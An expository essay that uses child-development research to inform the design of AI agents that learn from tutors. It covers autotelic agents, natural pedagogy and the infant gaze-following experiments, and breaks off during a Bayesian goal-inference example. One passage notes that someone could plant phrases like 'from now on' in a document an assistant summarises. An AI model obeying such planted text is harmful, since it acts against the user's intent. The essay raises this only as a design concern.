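# Designing AI agents that learn from a tutor: what child development suggests and where the comparison fails

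## What a teachable agent is and what is borrowed from children

A teachable agent is a robot or program that learns both from its own experience and from a tutor's help. The tutor can be a person or another machine. A tutoring signal is anything the tutor does to help, such as giving a demonstration, praise, a correction, a description or an instruction, or proposing a task. Designers of these agents come mainly from robotics and machine learning, and they take many ideas from psychologists who study how young children learn from adults. In educational software, the term means nearly the reverse. *Teachable Agent* (2015) explains that it refers there to a program that acts as a naive pupil so that a human student learns by teaching it.

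Suppose a four-year-old and her father are sitting on the floor with a box of wooden blocks, and he wants her to build a pyramid. He builds a small one while she watches, and catches her eye before he sets down the top block. She tries it with the biggest block on top, and it falls over. He slides that block back to her, taps the floor and says "this one goes at the bottom". Then he lets her try again without helping. She gets it this time and starts on what she says is a castle.

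Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied lessons much like this one, and psychologists still use their account of what the adult does. Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 talk, lists the main jobs: finding a task that is hard but manageable and drawing the learner into it, pointing out what the learner has overlooked, removing distractions, cutting down the number of things to handle at once, reminding, keeping the learner going, and showing how it is done. Wood also calls holding back a fundamental problem in teaching, because the tutor has to leave the learner room to try. In one of the talk's examples a six-year-old girl helps a boy who cannot yet "count on" from a ten-pence coin. She picks up the coin, says that it is ten, counts the pennies slowly from there, and lets him do the next count alone. The next day he could do a range of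 such tasks without her. (The researchers had picked children who were just about to grasp the idea, and most of the other young helpers were not nearly so good.)

If a robot arm takes the daughter's place, the father's glance has no effect unless an engineer has programmed the robot to detect glances. The robot receives the demonstration as images of a human hand and has to translate the hand's movements into movements of its gripper. The father may be teaching the whole pyramid, the order of the moves, or only the position of the big block. "This one goes at the bottom" could be an order about one block or a rule about big blocks. When the pyramid is finished, a conventional robot stops, because nobody has programmed it to set itself a new goal, such as building a castle.

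A language agent, a program built around a large language model that acts as well as talks, handles the father's sentence much more easily, but it can still miss what he left out. In *Teaching Robots What Really Matters*, Bild describes a household robot that fetches a cup of coffee and carries it straight over an expensive laptop because the owner never said not to. The article is about FLEX, an MIT system that uses plain-language corrections to improve a robot's behaviour. Chu (2026), in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, reports that a robot with FLEX follows the explicit instruction and also generalises from it.

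### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine as one teaches a child goes back to Turing (1950), which also proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thinking. Turing estimated that sixty people, programming steadily for fifty years, might write a program able to play the game, and wanted a faster method. Since an adult mind is the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience, Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. The experimenter would try one child program, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next change to correct it.

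The proposal rests on a guess about children. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because so little mechanism would be easy to program. Wood's view is nearly the opposite, at least about learning from others: babies come with some knowledge of the social world and expect help. Once they can reach, they look at a nearby person as they stretch for an object that is too far away. Wood interprets the look as a sign that they expect help, but puts a question mark after this interpretation. If it is right, part of what makes a child teachable is there before the teaching starts, and a machine with blank sheets will lack it until somebody builds it in.

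Turing also saw the limits of reward and punishment. He proposed building the machine so that events shortly before a punishment became less likely to recur and events shortly before a reward became more likely. He had tried this on a simple machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. If the teacher has no other channel, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰), but conveying a string of a thousand letters, each equally likely to be any of twenty-six, would take about 4,700. Turing's own example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guesswork, with a blow for every wrong guess.

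Turing therefore called for other, "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs no particular senses so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. The paper suggests starting either with chess or by giving a machine good sense organs and then following "the normal teaching of a child", pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

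### Direct instruction, free play and guided play

"The normal teaching of a child" covers several things. *Accessing the Inaccessible* (Zosh, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2018) sorts them by who starts the activity and who then directs it.

In free play, the child starts and directs the activity with no learning goal, such as playing with a heap of blocks without planning to build anything in particular. In direct instruction, the adult does both, even if the lesson is presented as a game. For example, a mother might decide to teach shapes, lay out the blocks, count their sides and steer each one to its hole. In guided play, the adult sets up the situation with a learning goal in mind and the child directs the play. Zosh and colleagues also describe co-opted play, in which the child starts the play and the adult takes over, as when a child is building a circus from blocks and a parent announces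 that the animals live in a zoo.

*The Theoretical and Methodological Opportunities Afforded by Guided Play With Young Children* (Yu, Shafto and colleagues, 2018) describes guided play as child-led and adult-assisted. In its example of good guidance, a child believes that a triangle must have its point at the top, and the adult shows the child a triangle with its point at the bottom instead of reciting the definition. A child with a different misconception, such as believing that all the angles must be sharp, needs a different triangle.

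Both groups cite a meta-analysis of 164 studies in which assisted discovery, a broader term for arrangements of this kind, gave better results than unassisted discovery or explicit instruction. That is decent evidence for the mixture, but an engineer who wants to copy guided play still has to guess which kinds of guidance matter. As Yu and colleagues point out, "guidance" in this research has meant modelling, questioning, encouragement and feedback, and it is unclear which of these produced the better results.

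Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Teachable Autotelic Agents*, match the three modes to three kinds of artificial learner. An agent that depends on a tutor for its tasks and signals corresponds to direct instruction. An agent that explores alone, using signals it generates itself, corresponds to free play. An agent that learns in both ways corresponds to guided play, but when they wrote the paper they could find only first steps towards one. The match is loose, since a child in a lesson can still daydream, but it shows what each kind of agent lacks.

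### The machine-learning ideas involved

**Reinforcement learning** is trial-and-error learning from a reward, which ACM (2025) defines as a signal about the quality of an agent's behaviour. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule for picking its next action, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps later is worth 0.81. A robot arm might get 1 when its tower stands and 0 otherwise, and it may try for a very long time before it gets its first 1. The method produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and a version that uses human feedback is part of ChatGPT's training.

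An ordinary policy chooses an action based on the current situation. A **goal-conditioned policy** also takes a goal as input, so one agent can learn many tasks. With a red and a blue block on the table, for example, the goal "red on blue" sends the gripper to the red block, and "blue on red" sends it to the blue one. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The function matters for teaching because an agent that has only the words "red on blue", and cannot check whether red is on blue, cannot practise alone.

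**Inverse reinforcement learning** starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Suppose a person guides a robot's arm across a table and around a laptop. A wish to protect the laptop would explain that path, but so would a preference for the left side of the table, and one demonstration is not enough to tell which is right. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes a method called Masked IRL that uses language models to address this ambiguity. One model fills out the user's vague instruction using the demonstrations, and another narrows down which details should affect the robot's motion.

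**Autotelic agents** (from the Greek for "self" and "end") set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Colas and colleagues distinguish them from agents with a simpler kind of curiosity, which get a bonus for meeting something new or surprising but don't represent goals. An autotelic robot with a box of blocks might practise pushing two together, then stacking them, then stacking three, without being told to.

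Such an agent needs a way to decide what to practise next. One that works well is learning progress, the change in the agent's own success rate. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built this measure into a language-model agent in a small text world. For each goal, the system estimates the agent's current chance of success and compares it with an earlier estimate. A goal that has gone from 20% to 50% scores 0.3, while goals that the agent has already mastered or that stay out of reach score about 0. The agent picks goals mostly in proportion to these scores. Because the system uses the absolute size of the change, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The language model lets the estimate for one goal inform the estimates for goals with similar meanings. The agent mastered every goal in the test world, which earlier methods failed to do unless experts had sorted the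 goals into groups. However, the researchers supplied the goals, and the agent had no tutor.

### The checklist

Sigaud and colleagues first posted their paper in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023. They argue that an autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, is a better starting point for a teachable machine than a standard reinforcement learner, because children also have their own goals before anyone teaches them. But such an agent lacks the social side of children's learning. The researchers reviewed work on how children explore alone, how adults tutor them and how children work out what an adult means, and drew from it a list of properties that a teachable agent and its tutor would need.

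Some properties concern the learner. It should pursue its own goals, break hard ones into easier steps, understand language, and be able to keep practising alone what a tutor introduced, which psychologists call internalisation. The tutor should choose and order tasks sensibly, keep the learner motivated, and keep the work within the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks the learner can manage with help but not yet alone. The remaining properties concern their interaction. Each should have some model of the other, and the learner should infer why the tutor chose a particular signal and make its own knowledge and intentions visible.

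They then checked three agents from their own groups against the list. A simulated caretaker describes IMAGINE's actions, and IMAGINE turns the descriptions into goals. DECSTR first learns to arrange blocks and then connects the arrangements to words. GANGSTR, which also stacks blocks, received goals from a tutor under a protocol called Help Me Explore.

| Property | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with Help Me Explore |
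|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues its own goals | yes | yes | yes |
| Understands language | simple set patterns | simple set patterns | no |
| Tutor's descriptions steer its exploration | yes | no | no |
| Tutor proposes goals while it learns | no | no | yes |
| Infers why the tutor chose a signal | no | no | no |
| Communicates what it knows or intends | no | no | no |

Sigaud and colleagues concluded that combining the three would fill many of the gaps, though not the two bottom rows. They also say that the tutor and learner in GANGSTR's set-up model each other. That seems generous, because the tutor keeps a copy of the learner's map of known goals, but the learner just takes whatever goal it is given.

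The list came from reading, and no experiment removed the properties one at a time to see which ones an agent can do without. Some properties may therefore be on the list only because children have them, which limits its value as a design guide.

The paper also reflects its time, most clearly in what it says about language. None of the three agents got beyond template sentences, and the 2023 version mentions large language models near the end, as an opportunity. Those models have since made that assessment out of date. Three of the paper's six authors also worked on MAGELLAN, whose agent takes its goals in natural language, and robots running FLEX accept corrections in ordinary English.

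Better language alone does not give an agent the other items in the table. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, points out that "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which side of the fridge the jars should stand on, and that a single demonstration shows both. Fluency also does not give an agent a child's, or even an adult's, taste in goals. Some designers now ask a language model which problems would be interesting to learn next, on the theory that it has absorbed human notions of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the two directly and found that the models chose differently from people.

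### Why it matters who can teach

In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer decides what the agent will try to do by writing the reward function, usually before any user meets the agent. An autotelic agent sets its own goals and computes its own rewards for reaching them, so the engineer has less control, and the agent may become very capable at things nobody wanted. For alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, such an agent is useful only if people can influence which goals it sets. Most of the people who live or work with it will not be engineers. They will have to teach it as a parent teaches a child, by showing, saying, approving and objecting, without being able to look inside it. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

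GANGSTR drops everything to do whatever its tutor proposes, so a careless or malicious tutor can steer it as easily as a good one. This makes it a poor model for a teachable agent. Sigaud and colleagues want later agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own. They expect that different settings of this balance would make some agents more teachable than others, as with children. If a machine works around people, somebody has to choose that setting, and it determines whether a user's objection has any effect.

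## Recognising when someone is teaching

The father in the block lesson caught his daughter's eye just before he put the top block on his pyramid. He may only have been checking that she could see. But if she took the look to mean "this is for you", she had a reason to study his next move more closely than if he had been tidying up. A robot arm in her place needs a way to tell a lesson from ordinary activity. The theory of natural pedagogy is the obvious place in child development to look for one.

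### The theory

*Natural pedagogy* (Csibra and Gergely, 2009) argues that human communication evolved to pass on general knowledge, including knowledge a learner could hardly pick up by watching. A child who sees an adult soak beans overnight can't tell that the soaking matters and the colour of the bowl doesn't. According to the theory, babies are born prepared for adults to show them such things on purpose.

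Babies recognise when someone is teaching them by pedagogical cues, which psychologists usually call ostensive cues. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three that babies may recognise from about four or five months: eye contact, infant-directed speech (the high, swooping voice that adults use with babies) and turn-taking, where the adult responds to what the baby does. Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, describe how the baby is supposed to interpret these cues: it understands that someone is addressing it, expects that person to refer to something, and takes what follows as information about a kind of thing. If a mother looks at her son, then at a rattle, and shakes it, he should conclude that rattles make a noise, not just that this one did. Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, adds that babies can tell that someone means to communicate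 before they know what the message is.

The theory of natural pedagogy makes a strong claim about what babies inherit. In the critical review *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, Heyes describes the supposed inheritance as a package of biases and skills that natural selection favoured because it made children receptive to teaching. If babies have it, they should follow an adult's gaze mainly after a cue, generalise from a single taught example, and copy a taught action faithfully even when part of it looks pointless.

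*Social cognition* describes an experiment in which an adult switched on a light by touching a box with their head. Babies quickly learned this odd method if the adult had made eye contact first, but hardly any did otherwise.

In the best-known result on generalising, from a memory test, nine-month-olds who had seen an adult communicate about an object later noticed when a different object had replaced it, while those who had seen no communication noticed when the object had moved. This fits the theory, because babies can learn something about other objects of the same kind from what an object is, but not from its position on a table. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* describes a partial replication with Japanese babies, who looked longest at the change of object after eye contact but noticed both changes without it. Two other attempts to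 replicate the original finding failed.

### The gaze-following experiments

Most of the argument has been about gaze. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed short films to forty babies aged about six and a half months and recorded where they looked. In each film a woman sits behind a table, looking down, with a toy on either side of her. For ten of the first twenty babies, she then looks into the camera and raises her eyebrows. For the other ten, a moving cartoon covers her head for the same two seconds. In both versions, she then turns to one of the toys.

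The researchers scored each baby by taking the number of trials in which it looked first at the right toy, subtracting the number in which it looked first at the wrong one, and dividing by the total. A baby who got four right out of six would score (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, and random looking gives 0 on average. The babies who got eye contact scored reliably above zero and those who got the cartoon did not, even though both groups had watched the woman's head for about the same time (1.61 and 1.54 seconds per trial).

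In a second experiment, the other twenty babies all saw the cartoon version, with a voice saying "Hello". They followed the woman's gaze if the voice used infant-directed speech, but not if it used the flat tone of adult conversation. The pictures were identical, so the difference came from the voice. Still, each group had only ten babies, and the researchers had excluded another 21, most of them for inattention.

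British babies spend a lot of time face to face with adults, so they might have learned what eye contact and baby talk usually lead to. Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, took a portable eye-tracker to Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where carers engage babies face to face less often. They showed 22 babies aged five to seven months films of local actresses saying the local word for hello, with up to twelve films in infant-directed speech and up to twelve in adult-directed speech. After infant-directed speech, the babies looked longer and more often at the toy the woman had turned to, but after adult-directed speech they did not.

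This was only a partial replication. The babies' first look, the main measure in 2008, was at chance with both voices. The difference between the voices was significant only on one-tailed tests, which check only for an effect in the predicted direction. Hernik and Broesch also point out that less face-to-face contact does not mean none, so the babies could still have learned to respond to the cues.

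The most direct challenge came from Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*. They suspected that anything lively a person does will make a baby watch that person and then follow their gaze. To test this, they showed 22 six-month-olds films of a woman who shivered (shaking her head rapidly with her eyes cast down), made eye contact, nodded, nodded with eye contact or did nothing before turning to a toy. Each baby saw four trials of each kind. The babies followed her gaze after eye contact (p = .022) and after shivering (p = .027), but not when she had done nothing. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

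Csibra, Hernik and colleagues replied within a month in *For the record*, showing that the paper had used the wrong formula for its effect sizes, which more than doubled them. The correct formula reduces the effect of shivering from 0.89 to 0.44, which just misses significance on the usual two-tailed test. That doesn't help the theory much, because the same correction puts the effect of eye contact at 0.46, and the difference between 0.46 and 0.44 is no evidence that babies treat the two differently.

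Csibra and colleagues' objections to the design are better. Each baby saw every kind of film, so eye contact in one could have affected how it responded to the next. When the woman in the film did nothing before turning her head, the babies spent at least a quarter of a second less looking at her head and may have missed the turn. Csibra and colleagues also objected that nobody had defined "attention", which makes the explanation circular if an attention-grabbing action is just whatever makes babies follow gaze.

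Some of the same critics then ran a larger study, *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (2018), with a separate group of babies for each condition, so one film could not affect the next. They report that 94 six-month-olds followed gaze both with and without signs of communication. According to Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura's *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (2020), eye contact, shivering and no cue gave similar results, even though the babies had watched the shivering model longest. That is hard to explain with a simple attention account too, but it probably refutes the claim that babies this young follow gaze only when someone addresses them.

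### Whether cues help babies learn

Defenders of the theory can reply that following someone's gaze is only the start of learning, and that cues also affect what the baby takes in. *業績説明書* (Okumura, 2021), a Japanese summary of the researcher's own publications, describes a study of 140 nine-month-olds that distinguished following gaze from learning about the object. Either a pedagogical cue or an attention-grabbing one made babies more likely to follow gaze, but the attention-grabbing cue alone was not enough for them to learn about the object.

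Michel and Thiele (2025), in *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, explain how gaze-cue studies measure learning. The baby sees an adult look at one of two objects, and later sees both objects again. If the baby now looks longer at the object the adult ignored, researchers infer that it remembers the object the adult looked at and finds it less interesting. In Okumura's experiments, babies showed this preference after the adult used infant-directed speech, but not after the adult shivered or looked without giving a cue.

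The dispute seems less settled than Okumura thinks, since other results for the same age conflict. Michel and Thiele list one study in which eye contact, infant-directed speech and the baby's own name together made no difference to memory, and another in which eye contact helped in both experiments. The test also measures only whether a baby recognises an object shortly afterwards, which is much less than learning a rule about objects of that kind.

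Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues (2014), in *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, found that speaking directly to babies can help them learn from another cue. A flashing red square draws the eyes of eight-month-olds, but in earlier work they had not used it to learn where different objects would appear. Wu and colleagues first showed a woman's face saying "Hi baby, look at this!" before the square flashed, then removed the face and used the square to mark new objects. When the babies later heard an object's sound over four empty frames, they spent 47% of their looking time on the frame where the square had marked that object. Babies who had trained with the square alone spent 26%, about chance. A third group, who had trained with two puppets talking to each other, spent 37%, so part of the benefit may come from any interesting social scene.

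Reviewers have not settled the matter either. Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, reviewed 77 papers on gaze and language learning. They concluded that gaze probably helps by raising arousal, memory and attention more than simpler cues do, but that too few studies compare the two directly. They suggest that gaze may become a communicative cue over the first two years. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024), in *The development of social learning*, think that cues matter less as children grow, and report that 20-month-olds follow gaze equally well with or without eye contact. *The cultural evolution of teaching* argues that the evidence for an inherited readiness to be taught is unsound.

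Two large studies of gaze following don't show which of these views is right, because they were designed to answer other questions. *The Development of Gaze Following in Monolingual and Bilingual Infants* reports similar abilities in the two groups, based on tests of 322 babies at eleven laboratories in eight countries. *Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures* (Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues, 2025) reports that 809 nine-month-olds in Uganda, Zimbabwe, Sweden and Bhutan followed gaze to a similar degree. A study of that size comparing eye contact with shivering would be more useful than another dozen small ones, but nobody seems to have published one.

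### Inferring that someone is teaching

A designer can use the cues without waiting for that study. An agent cannot observe whether someone is teaching, so it has to infer this hidden variable. Suppose that people handle blocks in front of a robot and are teaching on a fifth of these occasions, so the prior probability of teaching is 0.2. Suppose also that they make eye contact on 80% of the occasions when they are teaching and on 10% of the others.

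Out of 100 occasions, 20 are lessons, and 16 of those come with eye contact. Of the other 80, 8 do. So when the robot detects eye contact, 16 times out of 24 it is watching a lesson:

P(teaching | cue) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

If it detects none, the probability drops to 4/76, or about 0.05.

Eye contact is informative here because it is eight times as common in lessons as outside them. A second cue with the same ratio, such as a slow, exaggerated movement, would raise the probability of a lesson to 0.94 if the two cues were independent. In practice, a father who looks at his pupil also tends to talk and slow down, so the second cue adds less. Shivering is presumably as common outside lessons as in them, so it would leave the probability at 0.2 even if it caught the robot's attention.

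These figures depend on the tutor. If a father keeps his eyes on the blocks and makes eye contact in only 30% of his lessons, the same glance gives 0.43. The Vanuatu study shows that this habit also varies between cultures, so a designer should measure the cues in the people who will use the robot.

Once the agent infers that someone is probably teaching, it should follow the tutor's gaze or hand to find what the tutor is referring to. It should record the result and how the tutor reached it, including the order of the moves and any steps that seem unnecessary. It should also consider whether the example illustrates a general rule, though how far to generalise depends on why the tutor chose that example, which the agent has to infer separately. It should pause its own experiments long enough to watch, but not for so long that it has too little time left to explore.

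A robot can cause problems both by seeing a lesson where there is none and by missing a real one. Suppose the father glances at the robot while he pushes the big block to the left to reach his coffee. If the robot takes this as a lesson, it may put big blocks on the left for weeks. If it misses a real lesson by treating "this one goes at the bottom" as an order about one block, he has to say it again the next day. A few repetitions are only a nuisance, but a tutor who sees no effect will probably stop correcting the robot.

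If F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a missed lesson, the agent does best to treat the event as teaching when the probability that it is teaching exceeds F/(F + M). With equal losses the threshold is 0.5, so a probability of 0.67 is enough. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed lesson, the threshold is 0.75 and 0.67 is too low. The agent can use different thresholds for different responses. It loses almost nothing by watching more closely, so it can do that on weak evidence. It needs stronger evidence to store a permanent rule. When the evidence is somewhere in between, it can ask, "Should I always do that?"

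### Gaze and movement in robots

A robot can also respond usefully to a tutor's gaze without any idea of teaching. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that Nagai and colleagues trained. An experimenter held up an object and looked at it. The robot's camera sent an image of her face to a small neural network, which turned the robot's head. If the object ended up in the centre of the robot's view, the network stayed the same. Otherwise, the training program made random changes to its connections. The robot learned to follow gaze to new positions. It learned to follow sideways gaze before up-and-down gaze because the images of her face varied more from side to side.

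Silverstein and colleagues then looked for the same order in babies, using photographs of a face surrounded by four objects. Six-month-olds didn't follow the face's gaze sideways or vertically, even though it had first looked straight at them. Twelve-month-olds spent 34% of their looking time on the correct object when the gaze went sideways and 18% when it went up or down, compared with 25% expected by chance. Eighteen-month-olds also followed only sideways gaze. A theory based on understanding intentions doesn't explain this difference. The researchers add that babies who learn gaze following this way might also understand intentions.

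A cue can also act directly on how fast an agent learns. Ishikawa and colleagues simulated a baby learning the value Q of following gaze by reinforcement learning. In simplified form, their update is:

Q ← Q + α × S × (R × C − Q)

Here α is the basic learning rate (0.005), S is how alert the baby is, R is the reward for looking where the adult looks (1), and C is the strength of the cue, from 0.5 to 1.5. In the favoured version, a strong cue also raises S. Starting from Q = 0, a neutral moment with S at 0.5 adds 0.0025 to Q. The strongest cue raises S to 0.75 and adds about 0.0056, more than twice as much. Q settles after about 1,750 trials, and the simulated baby then follows gaze about 75% of the time with or without a cue.

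That would explain why experimenters disagree, since they may have tested babies with different amounts of practice. But Ishikawa and colleagues chose this version because it seemed plausible and agreed with heart-rate measurements. They did not fit it statistically to babies' behaviour. For a robot, the scheme takes little computation but is crude, because the cue gives more weight to everything present at that moment, including irrelevant things like the coffee cup.

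Infant-directed movement, or motionese, may be more useful to a robot learning by demonstration. Ishikawa and Itakura describe it as the exaggerated, repetitive hand movement that adults use with babies. They say it can help babies learn actions, and suggest it may do so simply by drawing attention to the action. A camera can measure how wide a movement is and how often it recurs, so a robot could compare a demonstration with the same person's everyday movements. Ishikawa and Itakura also cite a study in which 18-month-olds imitated a sequence better when pedagogical cues marked the breaks between steps. A robot watching a continuous video of someone building a pyramid also has to find where each step ends, and a glance or a pause between blocks could help.

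### Cues in text

A chat assistant cannot make eye contact, and almost every message it receives is addressed to it, so it can infer very little from being addressed about whether someone is teaching. It has to distinguish a request about the current task from a lesson to apply later, and people often use the same words for both. "Use metric units" could apply to one table or to everything the assistant writes from then on.

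"Remember this" is about as clear as a cue can be, and "from now on" is nearly as clear. Neither is reliable inside a document that the user has only asked the assistant to summarise, and someone could plant either phrase there deliberately. A correction is strong evidence that the user wants a different result, but weaker evidence that the user wants a lasting change. If someone writes "no, put the invoice in the 2026 folder", the assistant should move the invoice at once but be slower to adopt a rule about invoices, unless the user gives a reason or has made the same correction before.

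Worked examples are harder to recognise as teaching. A user who fills in three rows of a spreadsheet and leaves the fourth blank may be demonstrating a format or may have run out of time. The assistant can look for signs that the user chose the rows deliberately. Three rows that each show a different awkward case, such as a missing date or a foreign currency, look more like a lesson than the first three rows of an alphabetical list.

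### If attention explains the results

Even if the critics are right that babies respond to eye contact because it is interesting, and not because they inherit a sense of what it means, the robot's calculation doesn't change. It still depends on how often adults make eye contact when they teach and when they don't. But the designer would lose the main reason for building in a short list of privileged cues. It would be better to let the agent learn which signs precede teaching in its own household. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to start. If the father regularly taps the floor after saying "look at this", the robot can learn to treat a tap alone as a cue.

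On the attention account, a cue is also less useful to a machine than to a baby. A baby can look at only one thing at a time, so anything that turns it towards the adult at the right moment helps. A robot with a wide camera already records the whole scene, so it needs the cue mainly to decide what to keep and study.

A designer should not adopt, without separate tests, the theory's claim that one example plus eye contact is enough to infer a rule about a whole kind of object. Experiments with babies give this claim little reliable support, and a robot that learned this way could misplace blocks for weeks after misreading a single glance.

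## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

Suppose the daughter has realised that her father is teaching, and he slides the blue block across the floor until it touches the green one. He may want blue next to green, or blue at the end of the row, or he may be showing her that sliding a heavy block is easier than lifting it. She, or a robot arm in her place, has to infer what he was trying to achieve, because the blocks will lie somewhere else next time and copying his exact movement won't help.

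### What children copy

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds can infer an adult's goal from failed attempts. The adult tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but a hand slipped off the end each time. With another toy, the adult tried to lower a string of beads into a cup but dropped them outside it. Ten children saw failed attempts with five toys, and ten saw the adult succeed at the same acts. The children who saw only failures completed the act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who saw successes. The rate was 24% for a control group that saw no demonstration and 20% for one that saw the adult just handle the toys.

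Meltzoff then built a device with pincers that slipped off the dumbbell much as the adult's fingers had. Of the 30 children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the 30 who watched the device. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age see goals behind the movements of people but not of objects.

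Children also copy movements when the movement itself seems to be the goal. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. If the mouse ended up in a toy house, the children usually just put it in the house. If there was no house, they copied the hopping and the sounds.

A more ambitious claim is that babies consider why an adult chose a particular method. The evidence comes from the experiment in which an adult switches on a lamp with their head. In the original 2002 version, by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 69% of 14-month-olds copied the head touch when the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did when the adult had been holding a blanket. The researchers called this rational imitation, because an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use their head,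 whereas one with full hands had no choice. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern using a toy dog that entered a house by the chimney. Of the babies who had seen that the door was open, 81% copied the chimney route, compared with 44% of those who had seen it locked, although the difference appeared only on the second trial.

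Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket was distracting the babies. They first repeated the original result. When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 babies copied the head touch, compared with 4 of 14 when her hands were occupied. In a new condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so the babies could get used to it. This time 11 of 15 copied the head touch, even though her hands were still occupied. If babies reason about constraints, the longer exposure should have made the constraint more obvious and reduced the copying. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also reports no reliable difference among 16-month-olds. In that test, 10 of 20 copied when the adult's hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible.

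A third explanation is that babies copy the head touch when the adult's posture matches their own, with hands on the table for support. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the experiments behind this explanation can be interpreted in other ways. All these studies tested small groups. Goal copying at 18 months looks well supported, but I would not rely on the claim that one-year-olds reason about an adult's choice of method.

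Older children copy even useless steps, which looks much less rational. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten, described in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, three- and four-year-olds watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, then copied even the steps that visibly did nothing. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop such steps. Adults over-imitate too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, a field study of people who didn't know they were in an experiment, 84 of the 100 people who saw a demonstration copied at least some of the useless actions, while only 18 of the 121 who saw no demonstration performed any.

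One explanation for over-imitation, the copying of useless steps, is that people think the steps are necessary. Another is that they want to follow a norm or get on with the demonstrator. *A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* argues that neither explanation is enough alone. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used familiar objects, which leave little room for mistakes about cause and effect. They found plenty of copying among 94 children aged five to eight, and it increased with age. The older children copied more when the adult did not make eye contact, which is hard to reconcile with natural pedagogy. In *'Over-imitation'*, a review with a table of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) concluded that the behaviour depends on context and is normally useful.

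Copying steps that seem useless is useful because a learner often can't tell which steps matter, such as whether beans need soaking before they are cooked. Sometimes the seemingly useless step is itself the goal, as with clinking glasses in a toast. A robot's list of possible goals should therefore include some that specify the method, such as "light the lamp with your head" alongside "light the lamp".

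### From a demonstration to a goal

The standard way to infer a goal starts by estimating how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the tutor did. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a common model of a person who is simply doing a task. Each action a in situation s has a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it leads to if the person acts well afterwards. The person picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). When λ is close to 0, they nearly always pick the best action, and when it is large, they pick almost at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions gives P(d | g), the probability of the whole demonstration d given the goal g.

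In an example adapted from *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), a red and a green block are touching, and a blue one lies further away. The tutor wants either "blue near green" or "blue near red", and the learner considers both equally likely. A tutor who wants blue near green moves the blue block with probability 0.68, the green one with probability 0.30 and the red one, by mistake, with probability 0.02. If the tutor wants blue near red, the probabilities for green and red swap.

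A literal learner assumes that the tutor is just doing the task, and applies Bayes' rule:

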